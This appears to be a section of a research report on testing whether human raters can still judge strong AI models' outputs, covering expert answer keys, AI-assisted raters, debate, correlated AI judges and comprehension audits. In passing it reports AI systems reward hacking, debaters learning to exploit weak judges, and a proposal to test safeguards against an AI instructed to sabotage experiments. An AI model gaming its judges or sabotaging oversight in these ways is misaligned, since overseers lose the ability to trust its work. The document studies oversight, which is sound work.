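Testing raters on errors that experts found in a model's ordinary work avoids the problem of artificial mistakes. But the test counts only the errors the experts found, so a rater who notices one they missed will be marked down for it.

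### When the experts are wrong

Every design in this section depends on someone knowing the right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on research calculations in theoretical physics, shows what can happen when the model is about as good as the people who wrote the answer key. The researchers first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When they reviewed these cases with the experts who had supplied the solutions, they found subtle errors in the solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to these problems were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

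Expert judgement was more reliable for weaker models, some of whose errors would have been obvious to a specialist. This is partly because weaker models make more errors, so the experts' own mistakes account for a smaller share of the disagreements. Suppose the experts' solutions are wrong on 4 of 50 problems. If a weak model fails on 15 others, it will disagree with the experts 19 times and be wrong in 15 of those cases. If a strong model fails on just one other problem, it will disagree 5 times, and the experts will be wrong in 4 of them. An answer key good enough for the weak model would therefore be misleading about most of the strong model's apparent mistakes.

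Scoring raters against such a key also understates their accuracy. In the example, a perfect judge would score 92%, and a team might blame the judge for the missing 8%. A sandwiching experiment would have the same problem, because the model is no longer less capable than the experts, who can't reliably tell whether the non-experts succeeded.

The physicists' errors were discovered because each problem had a definite answer and Astra's answer differed from the official one. On an essay or a piece of strategic advice, a difference between the expert and the model might look like a matter of opinion and go unchecked. Even in physics, reviewing only the disagreements will miss any problem on which the expert and the model made the same mistake. To find those, a second expert would have to check some of the answers on which the first expert and the model agreed.

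## Does AI help restore the raters' signal or replace it?

A developer whose raters struggle to judge a model's work can give them AI assistance or replace them with an AI judge. The choice depends on what the raters know that the AI doesn't, which the developer can't determine from accuracy alone.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

The comparison of rater committees with Sonnet by Shi and colleagues gave an opportunity (people right, AI wrong) and a risk (the reverse). For unassisted raters, the published figures imply this full breakdown:

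| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| **Total** | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An oracle router is a hypothetical system that picks the correct answer whenever either source gives it. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. No system that chooses between the two answers can do better.

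The opportunity is smaller because the committees and Sonnet make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, the committees would have been right on 62.5% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%, which is 9 percentage points higher than it actually was.

The oracle figure is a generous ceiling. On yes-or-no questions, even an oracle router choosing between Sonnet and a coin would reach about 83%.

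Comparing the committees with a second AI is more informative. Gemini was slightly more accurate overall than the committees, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

Some of the committees' corrections came from a general tendency to refuse more often than Sonnet. On simple tasks for a household robot, the committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that the committees accepted. But Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that the committees refused, while the committees correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. The committees were still right in 49 of the 66 disagreements, so caution doesn't explain all of their corrections.

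### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

A real router needs a way to decide when to trust people. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues based this decision on the AI's consistency. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. They kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the raters' majority vote.

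Routing sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) to people. The raters' vote was 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (14.6% of 10.8), from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. Using the raters' majority vote on every sentence would have given only 80.6%.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

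Shi and colleagues had less success. They tested routing in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. With all the held-out questions pooled, the best rules for combining unassisted raters with Sonnet added about 0.9 points to Sonnet's 67.0%, compared with the 12 points the oracle router would have added.

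The confidence scores weren't good enough at identifying mistakes. Sonnet's stated confidence would be higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unsafe household tasks, one rule also left 39 human corrections unused because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

Routing over the pooled items gained only a point or two in each study, so the two are closer than their headline results suggest. Jain and colleagues had one task and an AI trained specifically for it, whose confidence tracked its accuracy well. Shi and colleagues used general-purpose models on subjects that included deception, cultural knowledge and unsafe actions. A developer needs gold labels to check whether a model's confidence falls when it is wrong.

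### Evidence helps, verdicts mislead

Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of showing raters the AI's work, each with a separate group of people. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, for no help and two of the nine:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
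| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% isn't a published figure but follows from the others in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. This over-reliance also appeared when raters saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Neither a warning that the information could be misleading nor a bonus for accuracy stopped it, although the bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%).

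Showing raters the AI's evidence without its verdict was the only kind of help that significantly raised their overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. An AI that reaches the wrong verdict can still find useful quotations, and raters who see only the quotations have to reach their own conclusion.

The researchers then collected more evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, and routing with them reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so the raters had more practice than the unassisted group that produced the 89.3% figure.

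In a later round, unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, slightly more than evidence-assisted raters had scored in the earlier comparison, which suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, a negligible difference. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

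Practised raters may have learned to find the same evidence themselves. The AI could then add little beyond its verdict, which was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Help that improves the performance of a weak pool of raters can therefore worsen that of a stronger one, so a developer would need to test it again as the raters improve.

### When help removes the useful disagreements

Both kinds of assistance that Shi and colleagues tested showed raters possible answers. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidates in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini broke the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high.

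Sonnet's candidates barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. The opportunity therefore shrank from 12.7% of items to about 7.1%, and the oracle router's accuracy fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%. With Gemini's help, the committees' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

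In one item, an assistant told a user that their "demographic trend" made an eating disorder statistically less likely, which assumed the user was male. When the user asked about this, the assistant replied that it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the reply as deceptive. Sonnet's panel called the reply truthful and gave the correct reading as an alternative, and two of the three assisted raters said it wasn't deceptive.

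Showing raters the right answer alongside Sonnet's wrong one seldom helped. On a deception dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which candidate was Sonnet's top one, so they may have been choosing the one with the more persuasive justification.

Gemini's smaller questions could also steer raters. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, almost all of its filled-in answers favored the same reply. Raters who worked through them were mostly reviewing one preference split into several questions, even though they appeared to be deliberating.

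This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because the researchers ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and can't show that assignment was random. The assistants also lacked web search, which probably explains much of a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions. On questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points. However, the harm on the AI's own errors is consistent with the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found when they compared ten separate groups of raters during the same period.

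### Passing a discrimination test by repeating the AI

AI assistance can make saturated raters appear to have recovered. Suppose an AI judge picks the stronger model's output in 80 of 100 pairs in a blind test. Unassisted raters pick it in 60 pairs, including 10 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. When they can see the AI's verdict, they pick it in 78 pairs, but in only 2 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong.

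The raters' apparent ability to discriminate has risen, from a d′ of about 0.36 to 1.1, but they now correct 2 of the AI's mistakes instead of 10, and nearly all their labels are copies of ones the developer could have got from the AI at almost no cost. The developer can distinguish this from real improvement by looking at the raters' score on the AI's mistakes, but not from their overall score. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people who had seen an AI's answer also ended up close to its accuracy.

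Raters may also consult an AI without telling anyone. For most of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the instructions didn't say whether raters could search the web, and the researchers don't know how many did. A score that a developer records as "unassisted" could therefore include some AI verdicts.

### Does debate avoid the problem?

A rater who sees only one confident verdict has nothing to compare it with. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a remedy in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

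*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises mixed results from earlier research on debate. In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that, in this setting, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without the hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

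Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts. That would help a rater who has no time to read a document, but perhaps not one who has read it and can't understand it.

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, including a one-turn debate in which raters saw one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. Raters given the debate scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group, though the difference wasn't significant. They neither over-relied on the AI nor benefited from it when it was right. The debate gave them twice as much text to read as the next longest condition, and they may have ignored it.

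Carro and colleagues' own experiment is more encouraging. They recruited people with no expertise in subjects such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, people could question a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, which could be true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

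The improvement is statistically significant, but people's final accuracy was low. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so people may have done no better than chance after the debate. Simple ways of combining judgements were more accurate. Votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. In a pool that also included people who later discussed the debate in groups, those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. A developer could get a usable signal from raters like these by keeping only their confident answers.

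AI judges did far better than people on the same material before reading any debate. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite significant. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because the researchers deliberately balanced the human judges' starting beliefs. Even so, debate restored part of the human signal on questions that an AI judge could answer without people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports higher scores for AI judges on claims about COVID-19. With debate, AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%, and human judges scored 70.1%.

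Debate may be more useful for training with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. One player writes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained on mathematics learned to exploit the judge, so a weak judge is still a risk.

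### Can AI judges take over?

AI judges can replace human raters only if their mistakes are tolerable, and several AI judges are a poor check on each other if they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it calculates that agreement from the models' accuracies. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions. If they match on 91% instead, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers.

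The researchers then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arises because capable models resemble capable judges, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

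Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Their models are old now, so the exact figures won't carry over, but newer studies of AI panels find plenty of overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. The design-effect formula for raters who give many judgements applies here as well:

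9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a ten-judge panel is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when the vote is unanimous.

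AI judges can also stop separating models. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge score eight models' summaries of 445 contracts. All eight models' average scores for avoiding invented content rounded to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then had an AI list the facts, questions and details in each contract and check which ones each summary kept. The share of details kept ranged from 14% to 46%, a difference that the near-identical scores did not show.

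A wider spread doesn't guarantee a better ranking, and Fahimi and colleagues didn't test their ranking against people's preferences. On another dataset, seven of the eight models kept more details than the human-written summaries, although the writers weren't trying to keep every detail. The experiment does show that closely bunched AI scores, like a failed source test, are weak evidence of equal quality. The AI judge could also greatly exaggerate differences. When models had to fit several documents into 100 words, their scores for avoiding invented content fell by about 5 points out of 10, which the researchers attribute to the judge counting omissions as inventions.

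An AI judge can also fail when it lacks information that a user has. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* planted errors in good answers, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A model repaired 86.3% of the answers without help and 95.6% when a comment explained the fix. In the 205 cases where only the version written with the comment solved the problem, a stronger AI judge preferred that version just 54.6% of the time.

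The same judge had chosen the original answer over its damaged copy at least 96% of the time, so a known-flaw test that changes one detail would have made it look almost perfect. The judge did poorly when a model had rewritten both answers and the remaining error was mixed in with many changes of style, though these were also the hardest cases for the repairing model.

In real conversations, the judge preferred the version that had solved the user's problem in only 34% of such cases. That figure is less reliable because it counts ties as failures, and because another AI, which agreed poorly with a human checker (a kappa of 0.24), decided which version had solved the problem. The AI that planted the errors also wrote the comments on them, so those results show how much it helps to know what is wrong, but not how often users know it.

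Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep an advantage on questions of preference, where human judgement is right by definition. This is true of people's own preferences, but paid raters usually have to guess someone else's. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the task was to identify which of two replies the original user had preferred. Committees were right on 46.1% of the held-out items and Sonnet on 53.4%. Neither could see the earlier conversation, which the user had in mind when choosing.

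## How could a team run the test and act on the result?

No standard procedure exists for diagnosing saturation. The protocol below combines the methods described so far, and nobody appears to have tried it as a whole.

### A protocol

1. Choose one task and one pool of raters, then fix their time limit, reference material and tools. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of human comparisons collected for NVIDIA, let raters search the internet but banned AI tools. Without a ban like this, a team may end up measuring an AI's judgement.
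2. Choose two models whose success rates on the task are far apart, according to answer keys or programs. Calculate the score that a perfect judge of correctness would get, which is 50% plus half the gap.
3. Draw prompts at random from the real work and select pairs of answers with similar length and layout, so that a rule such as "longer is better" can't decide the result. Keep some unmatched pairs too, because the matched ones may be unusual.
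4. Show the pairs in random order and ask which answer is better. Ask about the source only after the last quality judgement, or ask different people.
5. Mix in two kinds of control. Some pairs should come from a single model, as they often do in training, with the experts' verdict as the gold label. Others should show a sound answer next to a copy with one planted error.
6. Give the same pairs to a panel of experts, to find out whether there is a difference to see, and to an AI judge, to find out whether the raters add anything to its verdicts.
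7. Set the equivalence limit and the sample size before collecting any data.
8. Look at the results for each rater and each pair as well as the average.

The team should do this analysis before cleaning the data. Wang and colleagues collected at least three judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The remaining judgements had a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly because the filter had removed disagreement. This filtering may be sensible for training data, but it discards the pairs that confuse raters, which a saturation test needs.

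### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a team pays crowd workers to compare answers to tax questions. On questions with known answers, the weaker model is right 45% of the time and the stronger one 85%, so a perfect judge of correctness would pick the stronger model's answer in 70% of pairs. The team shows each of 100 pairs to 11 crowd workers and two accountants, and no crowd worker sees more than one pair. Another 400 crowd workers each see a sound answer and a copy with a planted error, and say which contains the error. The equivalence limits are 45% and 55%.

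| Test | Judgements | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd picks the stronger model | 1,100 | 51% | 48–54% |
| Accountants pick the stronger model | 200 | 68% | 62–74% |
| Crowd finds the planted error | 400 | 55% | 50–60% |

The crowd's 90% interval, 48.5% to 53.5%, lies inside the limits, so the crowd's score is close to chance. The accountants' score shows that the answers aren't equally good. The planted errors make it less likely that crowd workers notice mistakes but are distracted by the models' styles, because the two copies differ only in the error.

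The three scores are also consistent with each other. Suppose that when only one answer is correct, a rater notices which one with probability k and otherwise guesses. The rater should then pick the stronger model's answer at a rate of 50% plus k times 20 percentage points. The crowd's score of 51% implies a k of 5%, and the accountants' 68% implies 90%. In the known-flaw test, every pair contains an error, so the expected score is 50% plus k times 50 points, and the crowd's 55% implies a k of 10%. The crowd therefore seems to notice between 5% and 10% of errors.

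The equivalence result alone is weaker than it sounds. Its limit of 5 points is a quarter of the 20 points available, so a crowd that noticed almost a quarter of the errors would still fall within the limit. To rule out a crowd that notices a tenth of the errors, the team would need a limit of 2 points and about 6,800 judgements.

Crowd workers who notice 10% of errors still provide a little information. When only one answer is correct, they are right 55% of the time, which gives about 0.007 bits per judgement. An accountant who notices 90% of errors is right 95% of the time, which gives 0.71 bits. Matching one accountant's judgement would take about 100 crowd judgements, even if the crowd workers' mistakes were independent. Unless a crowd judgement costs less than a hundredth as much as an accountant's, the developer has no good reason to buy more of them for tax questions, and the pool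 is saturated for practical purposes.

The team can use the AI judge's verdicts to decide what to do next. Suppose the judge picks the stronger model in 67% of pairs, and when the accountants disagree with the judge, the crowd sides with the accountants only half the time. In that case, the crowd adds nothing to the AI judge either. Before replacing the crowd workers, the team could try giving them more time or the relevant pages of the tax code, since the diagnosis applies only to the conditions tested.

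### Changing one number at a time

If the accountants had scored 51% instead of 68%, the answers might really be equally good. The team would then have to explain why accountants couldn't tell apart two models that are 40 points apart on the answer key. Perhaps the sampled questions were easier. Two hundred judgements would also be too few to tell, since the 90% interval of 45% to 57% extends past the upper limit. But the team would still have reason to doubt the crowd, which found only 55% of the planted errors.

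If the crowd had given 100 judgements instead of 1,100, the 95% interval around 51% would run from 41% to 61%. Raters who guess every time and raters who notice half the errors would both fit that result, so the test would be too weak to support any diagnosis.

If raters score high on the planted errors but near chance on the real pairs, the test may have a different fault. Raters who score 85% on the planted errors are noticing 70% of them and guessing right on half of the rest. These raters should pick the stronger model in about 64% of the real pairs. If they pick it in only 51%, the planted errors may be easier to see than the models' own mistakes, or something in the real pairs, such as a reassuring tone, may be drawing raters to the weaker model. The team should investigate both possibilities before it blames the raters.

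If raters pick the stronger model's answer in only 41% of 1,100 judgements, they are being misled. The 95% interval is 38% to 44%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are noticing a real difference and preferring the worse answer.

Raters can also be misled when the average is still 51%, if they lean the right way on some pairs and the wrong way on others. The results for individual pairs would show this. If 11 raters guess at random, they will split 9 to 2 or more unevenly on about 7 pairs in 100. If they lean 70–30 on every pair, in either direction, they will split that unevenly on about 31 in 100.

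### Developers who changed what they asked of people

The nearest documented precedent involves people writing answers rather than judging them. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's second family of open language models, describes how human annotators wrote example answers for the first stage of training. The developers compared 180 of these with samples from the model trained on them, and were surprised that the model's answers were often competitive. They stopped collecting written answers at 27,540 and put more effort into collecting human comparisons of model answers, eventually gathering 1,418,091.

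The paper describes the check as "manual scrutiny" and reports no blinding, no score and no definition of "competitive", so this was not a source-discrimination test. Even a blind test with an even split on 180 examples would have had a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%.

The decision was still reasonable because it didn't depend on the two being exactly equal. The developers argued that people can judge work they couldn't have produced, just as someone who can't paint can appreciate a painting. The model might have had little left to learn from human-written examples while still benefiting from human comparisons. The developers also gathered new comparisons for each new version of the model, because a reward model can become inaccurate on answers unlike those it learned from. A saturation test similarly needs repeating, because a new version may make mistakes the raters have never seen.

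xAI's staffing change in 2025 looks more like a response to saturated raters. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, the company cut generalists who labelled training data and said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes an email telling staff that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". Business Insider reported the number of layoffs, but Parashuraman, writing for Reuters, notes that the agency could not immediately verify it. None of these reports mentions a test that the generalists' judgements had failed, so the reason may have been cost or strategy.

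Wang and colleagues say they used specialists because people now bring models harder tasks. They required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, and software engineering work experience for code. Reward models trained on their 40,476 comparisons scored roughly 10 points higher than the previous best on two benchmarks. The specialists may not explain the gain, because the dataset was also more than four times the size of its predecessor and had more varied prompts, and the paper's main results don't compare specialists with generalists on the same pairs. The translation studies described earlier are better evidence that qualified raters notice more.

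### When no single expert knows enough

Some questions span so many fields that no single specialist can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking specialists to rule out wrong answers instead. For example, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

In their method, each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialty. The team picks a specialty at random and asks its expert whether that specialty's answer is correct. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

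The ruled-out options are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it picks that option one time in K − 1 on average. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, a model that avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions has an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. It is wrong on 30% of the questions, and it picks the ruled-out option on a third of those.

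Each ruled-out option gives less information than a correct answer, so the team needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels to get an equally precise estimate. That is about 3.9 times as many in the example, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

Yin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On medical abstracts, they estimated a model's accuracy at 70.4% using correct answers and 68.8% using ruled-out options. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the two estimates were 19.4% and 10.8%. The researchers also used ruled-out options to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

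In these experiments, the researchers created the labels from known answers instead of asking specialists, so the labels contained no errors. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies their effect. If 5% of the ruled-out options were actually correct, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would appear to be about 61% accurate.

The method also needs a list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can take this form, as when engineers each confirm that a bug didn't come from their part of a product. It is harder to see how this would work for an essay. Where the method applies, people who split evenly between two complete diagnoses might still answer a narrower question well.

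### Training on tasks that people can check

A developer could also collect judgements only on easier tasks and hope that what the model learns carries over to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. They trained a reward model to judge the steps of solutions at levels 1 to 3, then used it to train a language model on problems at every level, without giving the language model answers or human labels for levels 4 and 5.

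Its overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained with answers at all levels. Most of the improvement was on the easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which means it solved about three more.

Reward models trained on easy tasks helped more on hard ones when they chose between many attempts. In a programming experiment, a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked from a language model's 16 attempts at each harder problem. This method solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the same language model gave its most likely answer.

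The researchers could measure these gains because they had answers to the hard problems, which they withheld from training. A developer with saturated raters may not have such answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on easier tasks removes the need to judge the hard ones only if the results carry over predictably, and checking this requires judging at least some hard tasks. They give writing as an example of a task that people can judge reliably without clear criteria. Good results on writing might not carry over to research whose flaws people miss. The expert panel in the protocol could provide a small set of gold labels for this check.

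### Letting programs check the answers

If a program can check the answers, the developer may not need raters to judge them. In the tax example, a program could check how much tax someone owes, but not whether they should set up a company.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that automatic scoring still needs a target, such as a reference answer or a set of tests. Every new task needs new targets, which are expensive to produce in expert fields and hard to define when several answers could be valid. People therefore still have to supply judgement when they write the targets. They can be saturated at that stage too, like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, whose own tests often let faulty programs through.

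### Do people still understand the research?

Raters usually compare short outputs, but AI models now also produce so much code and so many experiments that supervisors may stop reading the work closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether the people responsible for this work still understand it.

An audit resembles a thesis defense. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the team. The team then has to explain at short notice what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. Team members can use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one member must give an adequate answer on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since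 the field doesn't know.

If the team fails, it has to pause any release that depends on the work until it fixes the problem. If it fails repeatedly, the company may suspend the unit's authority to release anything.

The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If 25% of a company's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the 17 audits would find no failures about 42% of the time.

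Bodkin and colleagues also looked at code review in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per line on code with detected AI use had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for all code. For code with no detected AI use, the rate had fallen to 46%, although people still formally reviewed about 80% of those changes. The researchers see this as a sign of reduced attention. But regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, over more code.

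No company has yet piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. Audits and source-discrimination tests would also miss different problems. Raters who can reliably pick the better of two code changes, but can't explain the system the code belongs to, would pass a source test and fail an audit. A team could also explain a design fluently but overlook an error in it. The team would still pass the audit if the auditors overlooked the error too, because the auditors' understanding serves as the gold label.

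The company could cover part of that gap with a known-flaw test, in which it plants an error in a piece of AI-written research and sees whether the responsible team finds it before release. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a similar proposal called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tests whether its safeguards would catch an AI instructed to sabotage experiments. They note that this proposal focuses on automated safeguards rather than on what people understand.
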